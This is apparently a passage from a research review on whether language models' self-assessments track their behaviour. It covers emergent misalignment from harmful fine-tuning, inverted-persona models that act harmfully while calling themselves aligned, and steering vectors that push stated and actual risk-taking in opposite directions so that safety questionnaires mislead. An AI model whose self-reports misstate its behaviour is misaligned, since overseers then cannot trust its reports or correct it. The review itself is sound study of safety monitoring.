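This habit can't explain why the code models' average self-assessed harmfulness rose from 0.02 to 0.36, because those models were never trained to give wrong answers to short questions. But random or irrelevant answers alone could produce such a rise. A model that chooses randomly between two words scores about 0.5, and in two of the four formats Vaugrante and colleagues also gave ambiguous answers a score of 0.5. They report that the code models often produced irrelevant output such as code instructions. This probably doesn't explain everything, because the full code model scored above 0.5 for both harmful (0.59) and evil (0.66).

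### Whether self-assessment tracks harmfulness

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-assessments track the models' actual state and could help with safety monitoring. Their main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessed harmfulness across the 15 models. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it can be high even if self-assessments always recover much further than behaviour. For example, stated intentions correlate with harmfulness at 0.90, even though retraining the trivia models removed about 90% of the added harmful intentions but less than half of the added harmfulness.

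The 15 models also include three originals that score near zero on everything, and any measure raised by the harmful training will separate these from the rest. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores gives the same 0.79 for all 15 models, 0.66 without the originals, and about 0.4 among the six retrained models. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, but these six are the ones that matter for what happens to a report after the behaviour is removed.

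So the claim holds in a weak form. Self-assessment can distinguish an untouched model from one that has had harmful training, and in the full-sized models it shifts back when the behaviour does. It is much less useful for identifying which retrained models are still harmful. The correlation also can't rule out causal bypassing, and Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may simply learn to describe itself as misaligned. They add that the reversal after retraining suggests the model has a consistent internal representation of its behaviour, but the behaviour and the self-description could also be learned separately and reverse together.

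### Unstable self-descriptions

Tracking also requires a harmful model to describe itself fairly consistently. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer questionnaires while playing various characters. Harmful fine-tuning made the answers more extreme and made models less likely to repeat an answer when playing the same character again. An average self-assessment of 0.6 may therefore come from a model whose answers vary between 0 and 1 rather than one that consistently rates itself as fairly harmful. The question format also matters, since Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models looked very harmful when they had to choose a word and much less so when they had to give a number.

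Tagade and colleagues found something similar with a simpler question. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B on several datasets to make them harmful, then asked each resulting model "Who are you?" 100 times. An ordinary model gives nearly the same answer every time and names its developer correctly. Most of the harmful models gave many different answers and often failed to name the developer. Most also could no longer recognise their own summaries of news articles, with accuracy falling to about the 50% expected from guessing. Only GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself normally, although it too got worse at recognising its own summaries.

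Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful training breaks up the model's usual character and does not replace it with a coherent bad one. If they are right, when a retrained model describes itself as "harmless" again, this may show only that it has become coherent again. This explanation fits the code models better than the trivia models, whose scores for harmful intentions averaged 0.92, well above the 0.5 expected from random choice.

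In the same paper, Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which raised its average misalignment over four tests from 0.03 to 0.49. They then retrained copies on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or recognising the model's own summaries. Misalignment fell to between 0.05 and 0.08, a retained share of 0.04 to 0.11. This is a more complete removal than in most of Vaugrante and colleagues' models, and general-knowledge questions are unlikely to teach a model much about its own character. The retrained models' answers to "Who are you?" would therefore settle more, but the paper doesn't report any.

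The paper also reports an experiment on whether self-descriptions affect behaviour. When the researchers trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on statements the harmful model had made about itself, the fresh model became slightly more misaligned than the harmful one. Statements from the ordinary GPT-4.1 had no such effect. Learning a self-description can evidently change a model's behaviour, even if neither the description nor the behaviour gives the model access to its own state.

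### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Harmful training produced a matching self-description in GPT-4.1, but Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that this effect depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each resulting model descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one and asked which it resembled more.

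| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent-persona models and the other three inverted-persona models. The security model was at least as harmful as any coherent-persona model, so a lack of harmful behaviour can't explain why it called itself aligned.

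The split is less sharp when the models rate themselves. On Vaugrante and colleagues' four formats for the aligned–misaligned pair, the original Qwen model scored 0.04 and the inverted-persona models scored 0.28 to 0.41. The inverted-persona models' self-descriptions had moved towards misalignment, but not far enough to change which of two descriptions they chose. This is the same threshold problem that affects one-word answers, and it means that two tests of the same model can support opposite conclusions about whether it reports its behaviour.

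Results from a second task seem at first to confirm the split. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The risky-finance model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 14% of the time when it was very harmful and 97% of the time when it was harmless.

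These figures are weaker evidence of recognition than they appear, because the researchers always paired harmful answers with harmless alternatives and harmless answers with harmful ones. A model that prefers the harmless option would therefore "recognise" nearly all of its harmless answers and almost none of its harmful ones, which is roughly what the insecure-code model did. The task seems to measure much the same thing as the choice between two descriptions. Pairing each answer with an equally harmful one from a different model would better test whether a model can recognise its own output.

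Both groups did poorly at a finer judgement, predicting how a safety judge would score an answer they were about to give. They guessed too high for answers that turned out harmless and too low for harmful ones, and showing them the answer first helped only a little. The coherent-persona models did no better than the inverted ones, although they should have if their self-descriptions came from accurate knowledge of their own behaviour. A model that plays a malicious character can call itself malicious because the character would, without any access to its internal state. We would expect such a model to predict its scores poorly, but we would expect the same of any model that guesses near the middle of the scale.

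The split also seems to occur outside Qwen. Llama 3.1 70B models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal advice chose the aligned one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time. It is unknown why the datasets divide this way. The results for insecure code are especially hard to reconcile, because the full GPT-4.1 trained on it rated itself at 0.59 for misaligned, while the Qwen model trained on it always called itself aligned when it had to choose a description.

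### Further training that changes the report

Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned the three coherent-persona models on one of three sets of 600 examples. In the first set an assistant claims to be conscious, in the second it denies this, and in the third it claims to be self-aware and able to reflect on its behaviour. They tried each set both before and after the harmful training.

Training the model to claim consciousness after the harmful data reduced both its harmful answers and how misaligned it rated itself. Training it to deny consciousness reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so what the model claims may not matter much. Both datasets present the assistant as an AI system that reflects on its nature, which may just strengthen the model's usual character. It is less likely that any extra training would have worked, since the self-awareness data did not have the same effect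 as the denials.

Models trained to claim consciousness before the harmful training, rather than after it, assessed themselves as more misaligned than models given the harmful training alone, but their share of harmful answers hardly changed. So earlier training about what kind of thing a model is can affect its later self-assessment without much change in how harmful it becomes.

None of these second rounds used corrected versions of the harmful advice, and none started from an inverted-persona model. Such a model would be a useful control in a removal experiment because it already calls itself aligned while behaving badly. If retraining made it harmless, the same answers would become accurate, so their accuracy would not be evidence that the model had tracked the change in its behaviour.

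### Separate directions for harm and self-assessment

If a model's self-description can fail to match its behaviour in this way, the model may store the two separately. Weckauff and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of the Qwen models. At every eighth layer, they subtracted the average activation during harmless answers from the average during harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction q. They computed a second direction, s, in the same way from answers in which a model rated itself as misaligned or aligned.

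The cosine similarity between q and s was close to zero in every model. A simple classifier trained on the activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones was unreliable at telling misaligned self-assessments from aligned ones, and a classifier trained on the self-assessments was unreliable on the answers. But both kinds of classifier worked on models other than the one they were trained on.

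Suppose an experimenter removed q by projection, as in the first section. The reading along s would become

x·s − (x·q)(q·s)

and because q·s is nearly zero, it would stay almost the same. This predicts a surviving report: a model that has stopped giving harmful answers and still rates itself as misaligned.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the prediction. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is 0.014 for this model's 5,120 dimensions, so near-zero similarity is the default for any two unrelated measurements. The two measurements here also come from very different text. The harm answers are free prose, while many of the self-assessments are a single word or digit, so the direction s may partly represent which word or number the model is about to write. Finally, q and s were also nearly orthogonal in the coherent-persona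 models, so their separation can't explain why only the other three models call themselves aligned.

Weckauff and colleagues measured these directions but did not add or remove them, so a later layer could still use q to compute the self-assessment. If so, removing q would change the model's answer about itself even though the reading along s at the earlier layer stayed the same.

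## Steering what a model says about risk apart from what it does

Weckauff and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for harmful answers and for self-assessments, but they did not test steering a model along either one. Kocielnik and colleagues ran this kind of test for risk-taking, using four chat models that had not been trained to gamble (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B). They added the same steering vector while a model made a risky choice and while it filled in a questionnaire, then compared how much each answer shifted.

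### Measuring the choices and the self-descriptions

The choices came from two tasks that psychologists use with people. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. A gain card wins points, while a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round. The model sees how many loss cards there are and what the stakes are, and says in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it says how many times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the model loses all of it if the balloon bursts. The score for both tasks is

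log P(number in the upper half of the range) − log P(number in the lower half)

"Behaviour" here means one number in reply to a prompt, and the model never turns over a card. The balloon score is also fragile, because it is based only on answers in the expected format, which get only about 4% of the models' probability.

The first questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about personality traits, such as being talkative or worrying a lot. None of them mentions risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined the answers using a profile from research on people, in which risk-takers score high on extraversion and openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the second, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race.

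### Where the vectors came from

The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways, using four kinds of material:

- Instructions for the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", contrasted with instructions to flip very few.
- The model's own choices. They ranked card boards by how many cards the model would turn over, then compared its activations on the high-ranking boards with those on the low-ranking ones.
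- Descriptions of a person who takes risks, for example by going skydiving or buying speculative stocks.
- Big Five profiles of a risk-taker, with words like "imaginative", "outgoing" and "careless" but nothing about risk.

They scaled each vector to match how much the model's activations normally vary along it. They then tested the model with the vector added at every second layer in the middle of the network, and again with it subtracted at the same layers. The effect is the difference between the two scores.

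A push of this size in any direction moves the answers a little, so they also pushed each model in eight random directions and measured every effect in standard deviations of the random effects (control SDs). They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 control SDs from the random average, in the intended direction. A random push should produce an effect this large about once in 200 tries. A cell is one combination of method, model, and task or questionnaire.

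| Source of the vector | Choices: cells that moved | Choices: median effect | Self-report: cells that moved | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker, Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

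A vector built from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as bolder, but they still chose about as many cards and pumps as before. Vectors built from their choices changed those choices but had little effect on how the models described themselves. Only task instructions changed both. The DOSPERT figure of 33.4 is the least reliable number in the table, because dividing by the random effects made the four models less comparable on that questionnaire but more comparable on the other measures.

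Even at up to eight times the standard steering strength, the effect of the trait descriptions on choices stayed within the random range on average. When the researchers gave the models the same texts as ordinary prompts, the answers typically moved 11 times as far as they did under steering, but the trait descriptions still affected mostly the self-reports. The difference between self-reports and choices is therefore unlikely to be only a side effect of weak steering, or of where in the text the researchers read the activations.

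### What the choice vectors represent

The vectors built from choices were very specific to their task. A card vector used on the balloon task, or a balloon vector used on the card task, had only 7% of the effect of a vector built for that task. If the vectors captured a general appetite for risk, they should have transferred much better. Removing the card direction could therefore leave the model's gambling on other tasks unchanged, so if the model still reported taking risks, it could be correct.

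These vectors may not represent an appetite for risk. A sensible player turns over more cards when there are fewer loss cards, so the top-ranked boards are probably also the more favourable ones. A vector built from them could make the model treat any board as a good bet. There is no obvious reason why that should change whether the model says it would go bungee jumping. If so, the weak effect on self-reports tells us little about how a real preference for risk relates to how the model describes it.

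### Task instructions and the number of cards

The vectors from the task instructions moved both measures, but they may not be a real exception, because "flip as many cards as possible" calls for a large number as well as risk, and choosing a large number raises the task score. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve directions for surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One came from the contrast between "Always turn over many cards" and "few cards", and another from instructions to choose a large or small number in everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. Steering with the "many cards" direction alone changed card choices more than steering with the instruction to take risks did.

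They then projected all twelve directions out of the instruction vectors. This left 32% of the effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), in an estimate that gives more weight to more precise measurements. Dividing the average effect after removal by the average effect before gives 14%. By either calculation, the remaining effect did not exceed the random range at any strength they tried. The same removal left about two thirds of the effect on self-reports.

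Turning over many cards is how a player takes risks in this game, so removing the "many cards" direction may also remove some genuine risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that cues about quantity may be part of the intended policy. But the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, so a vector can change the choices without relying much on these cues. The instruction vectors therefore seem to have worked mostly through quantity, though the exact share is uncertain.

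### Removing directions from the vector or from the model

The researchers used two removal tests to answer different questions. In both, they start with a set of directions S, such as all the vectors of one kind. At each layer, they convert S into perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, then project out each one.

In the first test, they remove S from the steering vector once, then add the edited vector to an otherwise normal model. If the effect disappears, it depended on the vector's component along S. In the second test, they add the original vector but remove S from the model's activations at every layer and token as it runs, including anything along S that later layers compute. If the effect disappears, the model needed S somewhere between where the vector is added and the answer.

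Removing a direction from the steering vector can have a different result from removing it from the activations. As an invented example, suppose the steering vector is v = (0, 1) and S contains only q = (1, 0). The two vectors are perpendicular, so removing q from v changes nothing. But if a later layer copies the second number into the first, and the answer depends on the first, then removing q from the activations removes the whole effect of steering.

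The table gives the share of each effect that remained when the researchers removed the other kinds of vector that affect the same measure. For self-reports, they removed one kind at a time and averaged the results.

| Effect of | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on choices | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on choices | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker on self-report | 72% | 38% |
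| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

The 92% in the first two rows means the choices have at least two largely separate ways of being pushed. Removing one direction from a risk-seeking model might therefore leave another working. The self-report vectors overlap more than the table suggests. When the researchers removed all the other self-report vectors together, the descriptions of a risk-taker kept only 7% of their effect.

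To test whether a report can outlast a behaviour, the most relevant step was to remove from each vector whatever it shared with the kinds of vector that move the other measure. Task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on choices after the researchers removed their overlap with vectors that move self-reports, and 102% of their effect on self-reports after the researchers removed their overlap with vectors that move choices. Own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on choices after the same kind of removal. So the part of an instruction vector that changes the self-report is almost entirely separate from the vectors built from choices.

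High retention is expected when the vectors hardly overlap, but it isn't guaranteed. In one case, projecting out surface features shortened an instruction vector by only 5% but removed 59% of its effect. The component along the removed directions was √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, of the vector's original length, and most of the effect came through it. Projecting out the vectors for the opposite measure typically shortened a vector by less than 1%, which still allows a component of up to about 0.14 of its original length. This small overlap could therefore have mattered, but the experiment showed that it doesn't matter much.

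Removing directions from the activations is closer to what we would do to a model with an unwanted habit, but it separates what the model says about risk from what it does much less clearly. When the researchers removed the own-choice directions, task instructions kept only 29% of their effect on self-reports. Taken at face value, this result means the model needs something along the directions that drive its choices to change how it describes itself.

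Kocielnik and colleagues report this result without interpreting it, and there is good reason for caution. When they removed the twelve surface directions from the activations, steering stopped affecting self-reports, while removing twelve random directions had almost no effect. Some of the surface directions concern numbers and rating scales, so removing them may just disrupt how the model converts the effect of steering into a numerical rating. The own-choice directions also come from a task with numerical answers, so they could be involved in the same conversion. The researchers did not run the checks that would settle this.

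These percentages apply to the effect of an added steering vector, not to a behaviour that a model learned in training. The researchers also removed directions without adding a vector, to check that the removal did not break the measures. In 6 of 40 combinations of model, measure and set of removed directions, all on DOSPERT, the score moved by more than three log-odds, a change in the odds by a factor of more than 20. Removing risk-related directions can therefore considerably change how an unsteered model describes itself, although these models had no trained behaviour for the removal to undo.

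### Setting the self-report against the choice

If different vectors move choices and self-reports, it should be possible to push the two in opposite directions. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector B built from the model's choices with a vector S built from trait descriptions:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS, rescaled to length 1

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A plus sign should move both measures the same way, and a minus sign should move them in opposite ways. If B and S were the same direction u, the version with the minus sign would be (1 − 2β)u, so both measures would reverse at β = 0.5 and never move in opposite ways.

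| Model | Opposite movement, plus sign | Opposite movement, minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11% | 89% |
| OLMo | 25% | 69% |
| Llama | 7% | 83% |
| Ministral | 1% | 70% |

A single shared direction can't explain these results. With the minus sign, a model sometimes turned over more cards while describing itself as more cautious, and about equally often turned over fewer while describing itself as bolder. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make its answers to a safety questionnaire misleading.

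The percentages are less dramatic than they look because they reflect only the direction of each movement, not its size. With no steering, the two measures disagreed in 19 of 48 cases, which is consistent with chance, so a fair baseline for OLMo's 69% is roughly 40% to 50% rather than zero. The researchers also left out Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, where the trait vectors did not push the answers towards risk.

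The earlier results already predict that the choices and the self-report will move in opposite directions, as long as the separate effects of B and S roughly add up, so this experiment mainly confirms that they do. Suppose B raises the choice score by 10 and the self-report by 1, while S raises only the self-report, by 6. Adding half of B and subtracting half of S would then change the choice score by 5 and the self-report by 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, before rescaling.

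The models' self-reports and choices were weakly linked on average, but the link was substantial for some vectors. In Ministral, one vector built from card choices also raised self-reported risk on DOSPERT by 15 control SDs, and combinations using that vector moved self-reports and choices in opposite directions only 38% of the time. Across the models, the more a choice vector moved the self-report by itself, the harder it was to move the two in opposite directions.

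### Why one trained vector can move both

These results seem to conflict with the work on Gemma, where a vector trained only on risky choices also made the model call itself risk-seeking, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kocielnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 12B | Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Source of the vector | Training on varied choices between two options | Mostly average differences between contrasting texts or boards |
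| Where they added it | One layer, last token before the answer | Every second middle layer, every token |
| Choices | The risky or the safe option | A number of cards or pumps |
| Self-report | Direct questions about attitude to risk | Two standard questionnaires |

The variety of the choices probably matters, as it seemed to in Cocola's experiments. In one question from *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, the model picks between a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that could get 1,000 or none. A vector that works across such varied scenarios has to represent something fairly general, whereas the card boards differ only in their numbers. To test this, one could build a vector by averaging activations over the varied scenarios and see whether it changes the model's answers to the questionnaires.

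How a vector is obtained may also affect which measures it changes. Let c and d again be the directions to which the choices and the self-report are most sensitive. If the responses are roughly linear, training a vector on choices moves it along c, so the self-report changes in proportion to d·c. An average difference between boards need not point along c. With the earlier invented values, c = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), a vector B = (0.8, −0.6) changes the choices by 0.8 but leaves the self-report unchanged (0.48 − 0.48 = 0). A vector trained on the same choices would change both, because d·c is 0.6. Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that some vectors move only one measure is therefore compatible with an overlap between what the two measures respond to.

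Some evidence from another task suggests that the two methods find different vectors. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that let Gemma identify which mathematical function a made-up name stood for. These had very low cosine similarity with vectors computed as the average difference between activations for the real function and for the made-up name. Repeated training runs also produced vectors that differed considerably from one another. A direct comparison would require training a vector on the card task and then giving the model the questionnaires, which neither group reports doing.

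Differences between the measures could also explain part of the conflict. The Gemma self-report questions closely resembled the choices, whereas choosing 20 cards has little in common with rating oneself as talkative. Kocielnik and colleagues' trait vectors might well have changed the Gemma choices, and the Gemma vector might not have changed scores on the Big Five Inventory. Neither group tested the other's measures, and neither paper shows whether the results depend on the model or on where the vector was added.

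Another explanation, suggested by Kocielnik and colleagues, is that fine-tuning on risky choices strengthens a link that is weak in the original model. This may happen when training changes many weights, but it doesn't fit the Gemma vector very well, because Wang and colleagues kept all of Gemma's original weights fixed while they trained the vector. Whatever turned the vector into both a risky choice and a matching self-description must already have been in the model, so training found a vector that used an existing link.

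Most plausibly, these models have no single direction for risk that all their choices and self-descriptions depend on, but some vectors affect both. If so, what a model reports after a removal would depend heavily on which vector the experimenter removes and which question they ask.

### A similar split for a fact in the prompt

A model can also say one thing and act on another when the subject is not the model itself. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that stated an object's colour and a sorting rule, such that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They kept the model fixed and trained a small set of directions in its activations, so that replacing the values along these directions with values from another prompt would change a chosen answer.

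| Directions trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% |

With the first set of directions, the model named a new colour but still sent the object to the person who matched the old one. Each figure comes from a single training run. In another model, Falcon3-3B, the colour it reported and the recipient it chose were less separate, because changing the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, could not apply the rule in the first place.

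The depth of the intervention may explain some of this difference. Steele and colleagues changed Qwen's activations at layer 34 of 36, where little computation remains, and Falcon3's at layer 13 of 22. An earlier change has more opportunity to affect both answers, but two usable models are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of other differences between them.

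## Explanations trained on an earlier version of the model

Steering stops affecting a model as soon as the experimenter stops adding the vector, but retraining changes the model permanently. Testing whether a self-report changes along with the model is easier when the report is exactly right or wrong, unlike "I am risk-seeking." Researchers can ask a model to predict one particular answer, such as whether it would pick option B on a given exam question, and then give it the question. However, models predict their own answers badly until someone trains them to do it.

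### Models that predict their own answers

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers. Their questions begin "Suppose you were asked the following", quote a prompt, and ask, for example, what the second character of the answer would be or whether the answer would be an even number. A model asked for the answer itself could have ignored the opening words and just responded to the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers compared its prediction with the answer it gave to the same prompt in a separate conversation.

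Before training on their own behaviour, models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Training on about 30,000 examples of a model's own behaviour helped a lot, even on six kinds of task that the training left out. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B, an open model from Meta.

The models could have learned to predict their own behaviour from the examples alone, without any introspection. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, against Llama's own 48.5%, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6% accuracy, against GPT-4o's own 49.4%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama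 levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out internally what they would answer and then extracting the property. If so, the predictions should change whenever the answers do. To test this, they took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. They ran the same test on other models, including Llama. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the old behaviour and the percentage that matched the new, counting only prompts where a model's behaviour changed.

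| Property | GPT-4o, old | GPT-4o, new | Llama 70B, old | Llama 70B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5 | 43.6 | 12.6 | 47.7 |
| Second character | 23.7 | 33.8 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Third character | 18.3 | 24.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| Ethical stance | 24.0 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| Among given options | 33.6 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 30.4 |
| Average of properties | 21.7 | 35.4 | 19.5 | 30.4 |

GPT-4o's predictions mostly followed its new behaviour, although on average over 40% of them matched neither version. Llama's results were more mixed. When it was asked whether its answer would be among certain options, its predictions matched the old behaviour 70% of the time, so on this question it kept describing answers it no longer gave.

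That figure could be misleading because the question has only two possible answers. If most of the changes went from "no" to "yes", a model that always replied "no" would match the old behaviour most of the time, even if it retained nothing about its past. The same objection applies to GPT-4o's good scores, but the averages barely changed (21.3% and 36.3%) when Binder and colleagues rebalanced the prompts so that guessing the most common answer would work equally well for both versions.

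In this test, as in a removal experiment, the model learns to report its behaviour before the behaviour changes, but here the change was small. When the researchers trained the models on more of Claude's answers, the models lost the ability to predict themselves, although early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help. A removal that needs heavy retraining could therefore destroy a report because the model forgets how to give one.

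The ability was also narrow. Models could not predict what they would name the main character in a story, and training on the simple properties didn't help GPT-4o tell whether a user's opinion had swayed its answer.

### An explanation of how the answer would change

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on questions of this last kind. Training a model to describe its behaviour also changes that behaviour, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports for self-prediction too. By the end of training, the model has therefore learned descriptions of an earlier version of itself. Guo and colleagues used this to test whether the model's explanations fit its old behaviour or its new behaviour.

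The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In the main task, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and was asked how its answer would change without the hint. In the second task, it judged whether someone in a Reddit story had behaved badly, and the removable part of the prompt was an instruction that presented the story as a post by a stranger. In the third, it decided whether to refuse a request, and the removable part was a description of the user, for example as a sex-education teacher.

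To make the training labels, they ran the original model M₀ on each input with and without the removable part, then wrote down what changed. They trained a model M to minimise

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

q is a question about the model's behaviour, e is the explanation that was correct for M₀, x is an ordinary input and y is an answer to it. E is an average over the training data. The first term is small when M gives the labelled explanations. The second term penalises M for answering differently from M₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. This penalty reduces the drift in behaviour but does not stop it. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Guo and colleagues used λ = 1 for the main runs and λ = 0 for the comparison without a penalty.

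In their worked example, M₀ follows the hint and the trained model does not:

| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | The answer would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | The answer would stay B |

Training on the labels for M₀ teaches the model the explanation in the first row. If the trained model gives the second row's explanation on a new question like this, it is describing its present behaviour despite what it was taught. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

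### Results with and without the penalty

With the penalty, the explanations followed the change in the model's behaviour. On test questions where the two versions called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. If the model were equally likely to describe either version, these figures would be 50% at most. The refusal figure may be lower partly because a language model judged whether each free-form reply was a refusal, so some apparent changes in behaviour could be noise.

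Such disagreements were fairly uncommon. On the exam questions, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. Let d be the share of questions where the correct explanations differ, and let s and o be the shares of those on which the model describes its current and its old behaviour. Then

difference in accuracy = d(s − o)

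With s = 0.79 and o = 0.21, a difference of 9.5 percentage points gives d = 0.095/0.58, or about 16%, so the result depends on roughly one question in six. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern on exam hints in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

The trained model's behaviour might have drifted towards something easier for any model to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the trained model with 78.5% accuracy, no better than the trained model explained M₀ and worse than the trained model explained itself. The copy's behaviour also drifted, and its explanations fitted that drifted behaviour better than they fitted the trained model's behaviour.

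Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model, M₀, better than the current one. The model's behaviour also changed much more. During training, the unpenalised model gave the same pair of answers as M₀ (with and without the hint) on only about 54% of questions, compared with 86% with the penalty. Most of the change happened in the first 1,000 steps, and almost all of it was in the answers given with the hint. The model had changed how it responded to hints but often still described its earlier response.

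These stale explanations are the nearest thing to a surviving report in a controlled experiment, but Qwen was still learning the old description while its behaviour was moving away from it. Before training, when asked the same questions with a few examples to copy, it gave the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time. Training then rewarded the old description to the end. The result shows that training can teach a model an accurate account of what it used to do, but not that a description the model already had would persist after training on it stopped.

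### Whether the same activations drive the answer and the explanation

Guo and colleagues suspect that, with the penalty, the model learns to reuse the computation that produces its answers when it explains them. They tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. They paired exam questions that had the same hint but different correct explanations, because removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. Then they copied the activations at one layer and one token from the first prompt to the second, and measured how far this moved the output towards that of the first prompt:

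(patched logit − second prompt's logit) / (first prompt's logit − second prompt's logit)

If the logits were 10 for the first prompt, 2 for the second and 5 after patching, the effect would be (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.375. They measured this effect separately for the model's answer and its explanation, at many layers and tokens.

In the model trained with the penalty, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the places that mattered for the answer also mattered for the explanation. Some correlation is unsurprising because both tasks require the model to read the same question and hint, so the comparison with other models is more informative. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model, but the original model could hardly explain itself, so its low figure is difficult to interpret.

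This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the similar layer profiles in the Gemma risk experiments, because it compares individual positions and includes a model whose explanations are stale. But the main test uses the answer given with the hint, whereas the explanation has to name the answer given without it. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with the answer given without the hint, the effects were about half as large and were correlated in only one direction of copying. They could not explain the asymmetry. The repeated test is noisier because the patched tokens differ between the two prompts, but it suggests that the model reuses only part of the computation.

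### When explanations follow the drift

The penalty may have its effect because it keeps the model's behaviour close to the labels. The model can arrive at a labelled explanation either by working out what it would do itself or by learning the old model's habits as a separate set of facts. The first method gives the labelled explanation only where the model still behaves like the old one, so training rewards this method less the further the model drifts. Guo and colleagues hypothesise that coupling needs high agreement between the labels and the model's current behaviour throughout training.

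Varying the penalty supports this. The explanations fit the current behaviour better at any λ above about 0.005, and the model's behaviour also stayed much closer to the original from about that value.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. When at least 70% of the labels matched, the explanations fitted the current behaviour better than the original behaviour. At 60% or less, they fitted neither. The model's behaviour matched the original on only about half the questions throughout, so a model doesn't have to stay close to the original for its explanations to fit its current behaviour.

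The 70% threshold is weak evidence about stale explanations, because the labels in this experiment never described the old model. Below the threshold, the model's explanations were poor rather than outdated. Guo and colleagues also had to use a learning rate five times higher than usual, because the wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. The threshold would probably change with the learning rate, and they measured it in only one model on one task.

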